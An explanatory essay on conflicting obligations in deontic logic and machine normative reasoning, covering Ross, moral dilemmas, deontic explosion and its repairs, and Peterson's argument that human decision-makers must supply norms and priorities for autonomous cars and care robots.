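# Conflicts of Obligation in Machine Normative Reasoning and the Role of Human Decision-Makers

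## What is a conflict of obligations, and what would it mean for a machine to settle one?

A conflict of obligations is a situation in which an agent has two or more obligations and cannot meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the case of a criminal defence lawyer who ought to keep a client's disclosures confidential and also ought to tell the court if that client commits perjury. Moral philosophers have discussed such cases since Plato. These conflicts now concern logicians and engineers too, because a machine that acts on rules about what it ought to do may have two rules that require incompatible acts. Anyone who works on machine normative reasoning, the automated derivation of what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, has to plan for such conflicts. A designer can try to build a system that reaches a verdict by itself, or can give people a part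 in the reasoning and decide how large a part and when.

The basic unit of normative reasoning is the norm, a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Most norms are conditional. "If the light is red, stop" creates an obligation only when the light is red. Logicians write Op for "p is obligatory", and they call the step from a conditional norm and its condition to a current obligation detachment. Because obligations depend on conditions, two norms can coexist for years and conflict only when both their conditions hold at once.

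### Obligations that hold unless something outweighs them

Much of the vocabulary for these cases comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and finds that he could instead bring relief to the victims of an accident. He is sure that he should break the appointment. He explains that two duties apply to him, keeping promises and relieving distress, and that in these circumstances the second is "more of a duty". Each is a prima facie obligation, which holds unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand. What he ought to do after weighing everything is his all-things-considered obligation, which Ross himself called duty proper.

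He meant that a promise keeps its force even when another obligation overrides it, and he apologised for the Latin because it suggests an obligation that may turn out to be an illusion. The person who breaks the promise rightly feels some compunction and ought to make it up to the friend somehow. Overriding an obligation is therefore different from deleting it, and a program that deletes the overridden norm also removes the basis for whatever the agent owes afterwards.

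Ross listed prima facie obligations to keep promises, make amends for wrongs one has done, repay services one has received, uphold justice, do good to others, improve oneself, and not injure anyone. He did not claim that the list was complete, and he ranked it only in part, holding that the duty not to injure people is generally more binding than the duty to help them.

Getting from the list to a verdict is harder. Ross considered two theories that offered a procedure and rejected both. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, can never be broken to fulfil duties such as relieving distress, which gives the wrong verdict in the case of the accident. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce the most good, so that every conflict becomes a comparison of outcomes. Ross objected with a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce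 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Few people would think the extra unit enough to justify breaking the promise. He added that Moore's theory has a gap too, because anyone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure needs an opinion on which is the greater good, and that opinion has no logical basis.

On his account, one can only study the situation until one forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one obligation weighs more than the other. He thought the general principles self-evident, as axioms are, but held that the verdict on a particular case is neither self-evident nor deducible from them. He likened that verdict to a judgement on the beauty of a poem. He also compared prima facie duties to forces on a body, each of which tends to move it one way while its actual path depends on all of them together. But forces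 add up by a known rule, and on his view duties do not. If he was right, an engineer building a machine to reason with prima facie obligations would find it easier to write them down than to make the machine weigh them against each other.

### Conflicts without a winner

In the case of the broken appointment, one obligation overrides the other. Philosophers reserve the term moral dilemma for a conflict in which neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three cases. In Plato's *Republic*, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. He ought to return what he borrowed, but protecting people from harm is clearly more important. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student whose conflict has no such clear answer. The student's brother died in the German offensive of 1940, and he believes that he ought to join the fight and also that he ought to stay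 with his mother, who has no other consolation. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard in a concentration camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and adds that both will die if she refuses. She can't resolve the conflict by ranking one principle above another, because both obligations come from the same principle.

Ignorance alone does not make a dilemma. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) separates the person who cannot tell which act is right from the person who will do wrong whichever act she chooses. Everyone accepts that the first predicament occurs. Philosophers dispute the second, and the best-known argument against it runs as follows:

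1. The agent ought to do A, and ought to do B.
2. The agent cannot do both A and B.
3. Whoever ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both (the agglomeration principle).
4. Whoever ought to do something can do it ("ought implies can").

Lines 1 and 3 imply that the agent ought to do both, and lines 2 and 4 imply that this is false, so at least one of the four must be rejected. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, rejects the dilemma itself, which is the situation described in lines 1 and 2. Bernard Williams, in a 1965 essay, rejected agglomeration. Fives (2024) explains why that is enough, using the example of Agamemnon, who had an obligation to sacrifice his daughter and an obligation not to. "Ought implies can" rules out such a case only if one first joins the two obligations into a single obligation to do the impossible. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency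 and the Logic of Ought*, accepts Williams's picture of moral conflict but finds a blanket rejection of agglomeration too crude, and would allow agglomeration where it respects "ought implies can".

Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a different defence of dilemmas in 1980. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. By that test, a moral code can be consistent even if it produces dilemmas in our world. According to PhilArchive's summary of her article, she also held that guilt is still appropriate in such cases. Others have argued that if Sartre's student would rightly feel guilty whichever way he chose, then he would do wrong either way.

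McConnell answers that regret would fit the student's situation just as well. One can regret a loss without having done wrong. An army medic, for example, may regret amputating a leg with too little anaesthetic even though the soldier would otherwise die. Insisting that the student should feel remorse assumes the wrongdoing that the argument was meant to prove. Our failure to say which obligation prevails also does not show that neither does, just as an open question in history does not show that there is no fact of the matter. These replies seem right, but they only remove reasons for believing in dilemmas. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, goes further. He grants that some conflicts are insoluble but denies that they are dilemmas, because the agent has only one all-things-considered obligation, which is to do A or B. Sophie ought to save one child or the other. Some philosophers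 find that answer natural when both options are good deeds, such as gifts to two charities, but much less so when every option is forbidden. The dispute continues, and Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, reexamines whether every apparent dilemma can be resolved in principle.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, a machine needs something beyond the obligations themselves to choose between A and B. On Brink's view, it is obliged to do A or B, but that obligation does not determine which. If Williams and Marcus are right, the obligation it leaves unmet also warrants more than regret.

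### A car at a red light

Clayton Peterson, a logician at the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, supplies an example with lower stakes and more moving parts. Peterson (2020), in *How to Act?*, describes an autonomous vehicle whose itinerary leads straight on through a junction. The car arrives at a red light, where it would normally stop. There has been an accident, and a police officer signals that it should turn right. The car should therefore turn. But a pedestrian, ignoring the officer, is crossing the street and blocks the way, and the officer has not seen him. Now the car should stop. He tells this as a story; as conditional norms it comes to four:

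1. If the itinerary leads straight on, the car ought to go straight.
2. If the light is red, the car ought to stop.
3. If a police officer signals a right turn, the car ought to turn right.
4. If a pedestrian blocks the way, the car ought to stop.

At the end of the story, all four conditions hold. This is not a moral dilemma, since one norm clearly takes priority at each stage, and Peterson remarks that stopping at a red light has nothing to do with ethics. The case is useful because it is so ordinary. An engineer who checked the rule book would also find the four norms consistent by Marcus's test, because a car could obey them all in a world of green lights, clear roads and no accidents.

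Norms 2 and 4 both require the car to stop, but for different reasons. The difference matters once the pedestrian has crossed, because the car should then turn right even though the light is still red. A program that counted two norms for stopping against one for turning would stop at the right time by luck, but would then fail to turn.

Three tasks are involved here. To detect the conflict, the machine must establish that the conditions of norms 3 and 4 both hold, and that a car cannot turn into a street and stand still at the same time. The second fact is about cars and is not in the norms. People can also fail to detect a conflict. In this story, the only person who gives an order has missed the pedestrian.

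Containing the conflict means stopping it from corrupting other conclusions. In some systems of deontic logic, the formal study of reasoning about obligation, a single conflict makes everything obligatory, which logicians call deontic explosion. A car that reasoned in such a system could derive an obligation to accelerate. Peterson presents a logic that blocks the explosion and acknowledges that it does no more than that. The car avoids the absurd third obligation, but it still has two obligations that it cannot both meet and no verdict on which to follow.

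To settle the conflict is to give one verdict on what to do. A machine can contain a conflict without settling it, as in that logic, and it can also settle one without detecting it. If the car's code checks first for pedestrians, then for police officers, then the light, the car stops correctly without registering that the officer wanted something else. A coin toss would also settle the conflict. So a verdict alone shows little about a machine's competence, and we also need to know what the verdict is based on.

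### Where people come in

Peterson concludes that someone outside the logic must intervene, and he expects humans and machines to interact constantly. This interaction could take several forms, because people can enter the reasoning at five points.

| Where people enter | At the junction | What "without human input" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the logic | Someone decides that a conflict does not make every act obligatory | The machine picks its own rules of inference |
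| Writing the norms | Someone lays down that an officer's signal creates an obligation | The machine acquires its norms without an author |
| Ranking the norms | Someone puts the officer above the light and the pedestrian above the officer | The machine works out for itself which norm prevails |
| Answering at run time | A passenger or remote operator tells the waiting car what to do | Nobody answers while the machine acts |
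| Reviewing afterwards | Someone reads the record and changes a norm or its rank | Nobody checks or corrects the verdicts |

A car with the whole ranking built in can cross the junction without human input, and in the run-time sense it has settled the conflict itself. In another sense, people settled it months earlier, when they decided that pedestrians come before police officers. The first three rows describe design-time input, which people give before the machine acts, and the fourth describes run-time input, which they give while it acts. The same car can therefore count as fully autonomous under the fourth row even though it depends wholly on people under the third.

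Removing people from the second row is harder than it looks. If a machine learns from recordings of human drivers instead of from written norms, for example, people have still supplied the content of its norms, even though no one decided on it. Peterson's more basic objection to this approach is that facts about how drivers behave do not establish how anyone ought to behave.

Review after the fact comes too late for the pedestrian involved. It may help the next one, but its value depends on whether the machine recorded that it had faced a conflict. A car that checked for pedestrians first and then stopped looking has no conflict to record. An answer at run time can affect the present case, but it takes time to arrive. While the car waits, it has to follow a default that somebody chose in advance, and even standing still complies with norm 4 and disobeys the officer.

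## What does deontic logic conclude from two obligations that cannot both be met?

In standard deontic logic, the benchmark for other deontic systems, two obligations that cannot both be met amount to a contradiction. Dropping the axiom that produces the contradiction makes things worse, because the two obligations then imply that the agent ought to do everything. Neither result helps a self-driving car decide what to do at a junction, and logicians have built many other systems to avoid both.

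### The standard system

Standard deontic logic adds an obligation operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Permission needs no separate symbol, because "p is permitted" means that not-p isn't obligatory.

The usual interpretation relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Some of these worlds are ideal, in the sense that everyone there does whatever they ought to do here. Op is true if p holds in every ideal world. Three principles then characterise the logic:

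- Axiom K: if O(if p then q) and Op, then Oq.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is Op.
- Axiom D: if Op, then not O(not p). In terms of worlds, there is at least one ideal world.

Two further principles follow from K and necessitation, and they cause most of the difficulty with conflicting obligations. The first is inheritance: if p logically entails q, then Op entails Oq. This holds because "if p then q" is then a theorem, so necessitation makes it obligatory and K leads from Op to Oq. The second is the agglomeration principle, which logicians call aggregation: if Op and Oq, then O(p and q). It follows from the theorem "if p, then if q, then p and q" by necessitation and two uses of K.

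### From one conflict to every obligation

Suppose an agent ought to do p and ought not to do p. With axiom D, the contradiction takes four lines:

1. Op (premise)
2. O(not p) (premise)
3. If Op, then not O(not p) (axiom D)
4. Not O(not p) (from 1 and 3)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The obvious response is to give up D, since D simply denies that conflicts of obligation exist. But the other principles are enough to cause an explosion:

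1. Op (premise)
2. O(not p) (premise)
3. O(p and not p) (from 1 and 2, by aggregation)
4. If p and not p, then q (a theorem, whatever q is)
5. Oq (from 3 and 4, by inheritance)

The worlds explain why. Without D, there may be no ideal worlds at all, and then q trivially holds in every one of them.

Peterson's car gets into this position as soon as it has one obligation to turn and another to stop. Stopping excludes turning, so by inheritance it also has an obligation not to turn. It can then derive obligations both to unlock its doors and to keep them locked, and likewise for every other action. No behaviour satisfies all of these, so if the car acts on every obligation it derives, what it does depends on the order in which its software derives them. Using the logic only to check plans would not help, because every plan, including waiting, would violate some obligation. The fault would be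 hard to spot because each absurd obligation has a valid proof.

### What the repairs cost

Logicians also check that a repair preserves inferences people plainly make, since a logic in which nothing followed from any obligation would avoid explosion too. In the standard test, Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative public service, and his pacifist religion requires him not to fight, so he ought to perform the service. In standard deontic logic, aggregation joins the two obligations into O((fight or serve) and not fight), and inheritance then gives O(serve). The same two steps produce the explosion, so it is hard to prevent the explosion and keep the conclusion about Smith.

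Williams's rejection of aggregation blocks the explosion at line 3, but it also blocks an inference about Smith, who has one obligation to fight or serve and another not to fight. Serving would satisfy both, but without aggregation, no obligation to serve follows from them.

A compromise is to allow aggregation only when the agent could meet the combined obligation. Smith's inference then goes through, and p and not-p never combine. But the explosion still occurs. From Op, inheritance gives O(p or q). That obligation is compatible with O(not p), so the two combine, and Oq follows for any unrelated q. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) credits the logician Lou Goble with showing that many systems with restricted aggregation fail in similar ways. Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan prevented this by requiring every use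 of aggregation to come before any use of inheritance, so O(p or q) can't be combined with O(not p). Their approach passes the Smith test, but it needs two different obligation operators, and nobody has given a good reason why obligations should depend on the order of steps in a proof.

In 1973, Bas van Fraassen dropped the general rule that an obligation to do one thing and an obligation to do another imply an obligation to do both. He derived obligations from imperatives instead. On his theory, an act is obligatory if it follows from some set of imperatives that the agent can satisfy together. If the law commands Smith to fight or perform alternative service, and his religion commands him not to fight, then he ought to perform alternative service. But the statements that he ought to do one or the other and that he ought not to fight do not guarantee this conclusion, because they might follow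 from other imperatives that he cannot satisfy together.

Goble's own proposal keeps aggregation, at least in its simplest version, and restricts inheritance. If p entails q, then Op yields Oq only with the further premise that p is permitted, meaning that p is not itself in conflict. Nobody can consistently add that "p and not p" is permitted, so the explosion stops at line 3. But the restriction also blocks ordinary inferences. An obligation to pay taxes and vote does not yield an obligation to pay taxes until someone adds that paying taxes and voting is permitted. Similarly, in Smith's case, one can derive an obligation to serve and not fight, but a person must add that serving and not fighting is permitted before an obligation to serve follows.

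Strasser and colleagues object that working out which permissions are safe to add itself takes reasoning, and Goble's logics leave all of it to the user. Their example is a set of five obligations: do A; do B; do C or D; don't do both A and C; don't do both B and D. Any four of these can be met together, but all five can't. A user who looks over the set and adds that A, B and "C or D" are each permitted causes an explosion.

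Paraconsistent logics are a more drastic option. They reject the principle that anything follows from a contradiction, so line 4 of the second derivation is no longer a theorem. Aggregation and inheritance can both stay, but the agent still has an obligation to do the impossible, contrary to "ought implies can". Drawing on Goble's survey, Robaldo and Pozzato (2024) explain in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* why these logics have difficulty with Smith. The rejected principle follows from two simpler ones, disjunction introduction (from A, infer "A or B") and disjunctive syllogism (from "A or B" and "not A", infer B). A paraconsistent logic has to drop one of them, and most drop disjunctive syllogism, which Smith's inference requires. Some of these logics have special devices to recover his inference.

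### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus avoid choosing between the repairs by making inferences provisional. Their systems are adaptive logics, which interpret a set of premises as normally as possible. Each has a cautious base logic (one of Goble's, or a variant of it), a list of abnormalities (here, any conflict of the form Op and O(not p)), and a strategy for assuming as few abnormalities as the premises allow. A step that the base logic does not license can still go into a proof, together with the condition on which it depends. Smith's case runs as follows:

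1. O(fight or serve) (premise)
2. O(not fight) (premise)
3. O(serve and not fight) (from 1 and 2, by aggregation)
4. O(serve) (from 3, by inheritance, on condition that "serve and not fight" is not in conflict)

Nothing in the premises suggests such a conflict, so line 4 stands and nobody has to add a permission by hand. If a later step revealed one, the rules would mark line 4 as no longer derived, and a still later step might restore it. Strasser and colleagues prove that whenever the premises are consistent in standard deontic logic, their systems give exactly the same conclusions as that logic.

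They also apply the logic to Sartre's student, who has one obligation to stay with his mother and another to fight, and they add an obligation to pay taxes and vote. The logic yields an obligation to pay taxes. It does not yield an obligation both to stay and to fight, which he could not meet, but it does yield an obligation to do one or the other, as Brink's view would. Unlike Brink's view, the logic also keeps the two original obligations, so the conflict remains.

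These are the most successful repairs so far on the Smith test, but they have problems. A car that acted on line 4 before the proof was finished might act on a conclusion that was later withdrawn. The strategy that Strasser and colleagues prefer also takes more computation than the alternative. Their logics also produce some odd results. If someone ought not to take the train to London, and also ought to take it and buy a ticket, no obligation to buy a ticket follows, which seems sensible. Yet in one of their two logics, adding a separate obligation to take the train restores the obligation to buy the ticket, although the extra premise only makes the existing conflict explicit. Strasser and colleagues call this asymmetry peculiar. They also give a more complicated set of conflicts in which an unrelated obligation to do two things no longer yields an obligation to do the first of them.

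### Nair's argument that no logic will do

Shyam Nair thinks that the search for the right logic cannot succeed. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, sets Smith's inference beside an even simpler one. If drivers ought to drive at less than fifty miles per hour, then they ought to drive at less than a hundred. This is a case of inheritance, and the form of it that he needs is the step from Op to O(p or q). He then relies on two properties of any relation of logical consequence, understood as one in which the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. Monotonicity means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Cut means that if some premises yield a conclusion, using that conclusion as an extra premise yields nothing that the original premises did not. The argument is short:

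1. O(not p) and O(p or q) yield Oq. (Smith's inference)
2. Op yields O(p or q). (the driver's inference)
3. So Op, O(not p) and O(p or q) together yield Oq. (from 1, by monotonicity)
4. Op and O(not p) together yield O(p or q). (from 2, by monotonicity)
5. So Op and O(not p) yield Oq. (from 3 and 4, by cut)

Line 5 is deontic explosion. A logic that validates both of these everyday inferences therefore explodes, however ingeniously someone designs it.

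One can reject line 2. The legal theorist Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 how strange it is to infer "post the letter or burn it" from "post the letter". Nair replies that many philosophers think the inference seems strange only because its conclusion would be misleading to say. He adds that the step follows from other principles that are hard to give up, such as the pair that an obligation to do two things implies an obligation to do each, and that an obligation to do something implies an obligation to do anything logically equivalent. Goble's survey of twelve logics that revise the standard axioms supports Nair. According to Robaldo and Pozzato, only one of them, BDL, along with a slight variant, tolerates conflicts, avoids explosion and derives Smith's obligation to serve, and BDL restricts the principle about equivalent obligations.

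Nair's argument is valid, but it applies only to systems in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, which is what he means by "logic". He says that in a looser sense his own account is a logic too. Adaptive logics fall outside the argument because they are not monotonic, and he finds them strikingly similar to his approach. He has shown that a machine that can make both inferences without concluding that everything is obligatory needs reasoning in which either new information can cancel old conclusions or conclusions count for less than premises.

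He chooses the second option, drawing on the idea, popular in ethics, that reasons explain obligations. Following John Horty, he takes a good reason to be one that no conflicting reason outweighs. If you have made equally important promises to meet Sally and to meet Bill and cannot keep both, you have two good reasons that conflict. On this account, you ought to do whatever follows from at least one of the largest consistent sets of things you have good reason to do. Here there are two such sets, one for each meeting, so you ought to meet Sally and you ought to meet Bill. In this simplified form, the account is equivalent to van Fraassen's.

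Nair adds a rule for reasoning from obligations when one doesn't know the reasons behind them. One treats each premise "p is obligatory" as if there were a good reason for p, but doesn't treat conclusions that way. Smith's premises then count as a reason to fight or serve and a reason not to fight. These are consistent and together entail serving. The premises Op and O(not p) count as a reason for p and a reason against it. These are inconsistent, so they form two separate sets, neither of which entails q. O(p or q) follows from the first set, but because it is only a conclusion, it can't be combined with the reason for not-p to derive q.

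A program that reasons in Nair's way must record which obligations it was given and which it derived. If it saves the derived obligation O(p or q) to its database and later reads it back as a premise, the explosion returns, because line 3 of the argument holds on his account.

He also describes a variant in which Smith comes from a military family and so has an obligation to fight as well. Nair thinks Smith may still conclude that he ought to serve, since serving is a step in one of his two incompatible plans. That conclusion doesn't follow in the second adaptive logic, which restricts aggregation as well as inheritance, because the obligation not to fight is now part of a conflict and can't be combined with other obligations. Both treatments are reasonable. Nair's includes every course of action that some consistent set of reasons supports, while the adaptive logic excludes conclusions that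 depend on a conflicting obligation. Nair's treatment leaves Smith with obligations to fight, not to fight and to serve, so his conflict remains unresolved.

### Making the conflict visible

A logic that treats Op and O(not p) as consistent and goes on reasoning normally may give no sign that anything is wrong. Robaldo and Pozzato make this criticism of almost all the logics in Goble's survey, except adaptive logics, which keep conflicts in a separate set. In their example, a building has a fire inside and a sandstorm outside, and one norm requires people to leave while another requires them to stay. The situation is not illogical, but someone ought to know about it, and the legislator ought to change the norms.

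They built a system that distinguishes contradictions from conflicts. It applies "is in contradiction with" to statements that cannot both be true, such as "John leaves" and "John does not leave". It applies "is in conflict with" to norms that both hold even though complying with one means violating the other, or doing what the other does not permit. This definition, taken from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, also covers clashes between a prohibition and a permission, which most deontic logics ignore. They wrote the system in RDF, a standard format for web data that stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. Its rules add new triples until nothing more follows.

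The rule that finds conflicts compares how specific the norms are. If John must pay £3 and must not pay in cash, there is no conflict, because he can pay by card. If he must pay £3 in cash and must not pay in cash, every way of complying with the first norm violates the second, and the program adds a triple that records the conflict. The program draws Smith's inference correctly through a dedicated rule. It avoids explosion by leaving out disjunction introduction, which would also have filled the database with infinitely many triples. Nair's argument requires this choice, though here it was made partly because of memory limits. As Nair would predict, the program therefore has no general rule for deriving whatever an obligation entails, so it cannot draw the driver's inference from fifty miles per hour to a hundred.

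A more serious limit is that the system, which represents general norms as rules, can detect a conflict only once those rules apply to a particular individual, such as John inside the building. To search a statute for conflicts in advance, someone would have to invent individuals in every relevant combination of circumstances and run the rules on all of them. Robaldo and Pozzato admit that this is not ideal. They also leave out any way for one norm to override another, because they are interested only in conflicts where neither norm is stronger. The program reports any such conflict it finds, and a person decides what to do.

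### Choosing a logic

Each of these systems makes Smith's inference easier or harder to draw, and each involves trade-offs for the designer. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) respond to this variety in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* with LogiKEy, a workbench that lets designers swap one deontic logic for another and compare the results.

LogiKEy has three layers. The bottom layer holds the logic or combination of logics, the middle one holds a theory of what the law or ethics requires, and the top one holds applications and test cases. The designer develops all three together and can revise the norms or the logic after a bad result in a test case. This is practical because nobody has to write a new theorem prover for each logic. The designer defines the obligation operator O, in terms of worlds for example, within a very expressive language called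 higher-order logic, and existing programs such as Isabelle/HOL then search for proofs and counterexamples. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can answer every question in it, but Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often does not hinder experiments.

LogiKEy's developers intend the finished reasoner to sit above a machine's planner and assess critical actions before the machine carries them out, so the choice of logic would affect what the machine does. If two machines were given Smith's three obligations, one reasoning in Nair's way and the other with the stricter adaptive logic, only the first would conclude that Smith ought to serve. A designer could encode both logics in LogiKEy and see the difference within minutes. The provers can establish what follows in each logic, but not whether Smith ought to serve. The designer needs an opinion on that before the test can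 count for or against either logic.

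## Why might someone outside the logic have to intervene?

Peterson thinks that people cannot leave a machine to reason alone, even if its designer has formed an opinion about Smith and chosen a logic that agrees with it. Part of his argument comes from how his own logic works.

### Premises that run out

Peterson builds his logic within a framework he calls monoidal logics. It draws on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures using arrows between objects. Here the objects are formulas and the arrows are proofs. The framework starts with only two rules, that every formula implies itself and that proofs can be chained together. Adding a few more rules gives weak systems like those linguists use to analyse grammar, and adding the full set gives classical logic. Because each rule is added separately, a logician who reaches an absurd conclusion can trace it to a particular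 rule.

Peterson's logic for norms is one of the weaker systems and resembles linear logic. In classical logic, one can use a premise many times or not at all. In linear logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic*, formulas behave like resources that can be used only once. Deriving B from A and "if A then B" uses up both premises. Similarly, if a coffee and a tea each cost a pound, someone with one pound can buy either but not both.

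Peterson rejects two rules of classical logic:

- Simplification: from "A and B", infer A.
- Disjunction introduction: from A, infer "A or B".

Simplification, the rule that lets one infer A from "A and B", causes trouble with conditional norms. Suppose that p is obligatory if A. Someone who knows "A and B" can infer A and then derive Op, so the norm applies in every situation that includes A, whatever else is true. Peterson traces two problems to this rule. The first is the arbitrary strengthening of conditions, which he calls augmentation, where a norm that holds under A also holds under "A and B". The second is unrestricted detachment, where A is enough to create a current obligation even when B ought to count as an exception.

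He traces deontic explosion to disjunction introduction, a rule that both his logic and Robaldo and Pozzato's program omit. His logic also has no rule for copying a premise, and this absence matters in the first of his two examples.

### Three norms and one set of facts

He presents both examples in letters. To give them some content, imagine a care robot with three norms:

1. If the patient asks for privacy, the robot ought to leave the room.
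2. If the patient is at risk of falling, the robot ought not to leave the room.
3. If the patient asks for privacy and is at risk of falling, the robot ought to call a nurse.

A patient who is at risk of falling asks for privacy. This gives the robot one combined premise, which it can use only once. If it splits the premise and applies norm 1 to one part and norm 2 to the other, it derives an obligation to leave and an obligation not to leave. These are inconsistent because Peterson keeps the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The inconsistency doesn't produce unrelated obligations, such as an obligation to empty the medicine cabinet. If the robot instead applies norm 3 to the whole premise, it derives an obligation to call a nurse.

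Both proofs are valid. Peterson thinks the robot ought to follow norm 3, since that norm covers the combined situation, but the logic provides no basis for choosing one proof over the other. Someone could give norm 3 priority over the conflict between the other two norms. Peterson points out that this "requires the intervention of someone external to the system".

The difficulty remains even if the robot can reuse its premises, which may seem more realistic because the patient is still at risk of falling after the robot has used that fact in a proof. The robot would then derive obligations to leave, not to leave and to call a nurse, and would still need some way to choose which of them to act on. Norm 3 doesn't settle whether to leave, because it doesn't mention leaving and the robot could call a nurse from the room or the corridor. Whoever wrote it presumably meant it to replace norms 1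 and 2 in this situation, but the formula doesn't encode that.

### One fact too many

Peterson's other example needs only norm 1. Suppose the patient asks for privacy and also has a visitor. The robot can derive "the patient has a visitor, and the robot ought to leave". Without simplification, it cannot separate the two parts and conclude only that it ought to leave.

Peterson welcomes this up to a point, because the visitor might be a reason to stay and the logic has blocked an inference that could be wrong. But the logic yields nothing in place of that inference, so the robot has no instruction.

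The drawback is greater than Peterson suggests, because even an irrelevant extra fact, such as that today is Tuesday, blocks the obligation. A robot's sensors would report hundreds of irrelevant facts along with every request, and someone would have to remove them, or write norms that mention them, before the robot could act on anything. Peterson is this cautious because further circumstances can always defeat an obligation, and programming all of them in advance would take omniscience. He is right about that, but logics whose conclusions can be withdrawn offer another solution, because they let an obligation stand until an exception turns up. A robot using such a logic would still leave the room on a Tuesday without asking anyone, although it would also leave if there were an exception nobody had told it about.

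### How much intervention the examples require

Peterson concludes that "logic alone cannot tell us how to act". He writes that automating normative reasoning with monoidal logics would require "a constant interaction between human and machine". More generally, he doubts that machines could ever determine how to act by themselves through logical reasoning.

Only the visitor case supports the word "constant", because this particular logic makes every additional fact an obstacle. In the three-norm case, a person has to decide once that norm 3 prevails, and could do so before the hospital switches the robot on.

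The robot could choose between the two proofs without a ruling on that case. Any program that searches for proofs has to try the norms in some order. If it starts with the norm that has the most conditions, the robot calls a nurse. If it works down the list, it applies norms 1 and 2 and reaches the inconsistency. Ranking the norms would make the choice more explicit. So Peterson is wrong if he means that someone must step in whenever two proofs compete. But someone still chose the search order, perhaps to make the program faster and without thinking about patients.

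Peterson and Broersen (2024) examine choices of this kind in *Understanding the Limits of Explainable Ethical AI*. They used computer simulations to study automated procedures for ethical decisions, and argued that some technical choices made in building them have ethical consequences. Those choices cannot be explained as decisions made by the system. Reasonable people can also disagree about them, even when the algorithm follows the standard theory of rational choice and consequentialism, the view that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. A fixed search strategy removes the need for a person on the ward, but it may hide a moral decision in the code.

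A more deflating objection is that no logic supplies its own premises. Tax software doesn't work out what tax rates ought to be, but that doesn't mean it needs constant interaction with the finance ministry. This objection seems right. The formal examples show that the norms, and any method of choosing between them, must come from outside the logic, but not that they must be supplied while the machine is running. Peterson also remarks that one can only be horrified by the idea of a machine that determines its own rules. That horror may be a reason to want people involved, but it isn't evidence that machines need them.

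### Have builders of ethical machines missed this?

The formal point is modest, but in 2023 the organisers of DEON, the main deontic logic conference, thought that not everyone who builds ethical machines knew it. Peterson hosted that year's meeting, whose theme was "Theoretical and technical limitations of automated behavior". In the preface to the proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) object to the hope of building machines that would make better ethical choices than people. They write that researchers in machine ethics seem to have overlooked problems that deontic logicians know well, including deontic paradoxes and conflicting obligations, and that these problems bear directly on whether truly autonomous ethical machines are possible.

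The preface offers no survey of machine ethics to support the charge, and it lists conflicts between rules among the known limitations, along with computation time and incompatible ethical theories. The complaint is more plausible if it concerns the formal results, since someone can know that rules conflict without having heard of deontic explosion. Peterson and Hamrouni (2022), in *Preliminary Thoughts on Defining f(x) for Ethical Machines*, had made a similar complaint about ethics itself, that people who implement moral theories in machines have overlooked many fundamental ethical notions.

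Deontic logicians know about these limits but have still tried to build such machines. John Horty, whose account of reasons Nair borrows, gave a keynote at DEON about designing a machine that could acquire and use the information needed for everyday normative reasoning, the kind a robotic assistant would have to do "just to help us with simple tasks". He and Ilaria Canavotto proposed a method that combines written principles with learning.

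### Cases that no code foresees

Peterson argues separately against each half of that combination. His argument against written principles is that norms are general and need interpretation. For example, the care robot's norms leave unclear whether it has left the room if it stands in the corridor with the door open, or whether a patient who walks steadily but has just taken a sedative is at risk of falling. The designer can add norms to answer these questions, but the new norms will need interpretation too. Because no code covers every situation, he expects unforeseen dilemmas in which nobody can deduce from the code what ought to be done.

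This gives a reason, which the formal examples did not, to think that some premises will be missing when the machine is already at work. A designer could add a norm for all remaining cases, such as "if no other norm settles the matter, stay still", so that the robot always has an instruction. But the designer would have chosen that norm without knowing anything about the case in which the robot applies it, and staying still could be the worst thing to do for a patient who is about to fall. Peterson's argument therefore still gives a reason to doubt the quality of the machine's verdict, but it doesn't show that the machine would be unable to reach one.

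Peterson also thinks it too optimistic to assume that a machine can grasp what a norm means, because the meaning goes far beyond the formalism. That claim was easier to accept in 2020 than it is now that language models produce interpretations of general norms for situations nobody listed in advance. Even if the models don't understand the norms, a hospital would mainly want to know how often their interpretations are good, and Peterson's argument doesn't address that.

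### From what people do to what anyone ought to do

His argument against learning from data rests on David Hume's principle that one cannot determine what ought to be from what is. He adds that people who describe learning machines as ethical let the meaning of "should" change. A car can learn from data how it should drive to work well as a car, but this is not the ethical sense of "should".

In a later article, *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, Peterson (2024) applies the principle to the Moral Machine experiment. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected people's opinions about fictional accidents in which a self-driving car must choose whom to save. Other researchers have used the answers as a benchmark for machines' decisions. Peterson objects that what people think about these cases cannot justify what they should think.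 In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue more broadly that attempts to benchmark the ethics of AI systems fail and will go on failing, and they suggest shifting the emphasis from ethics to values.
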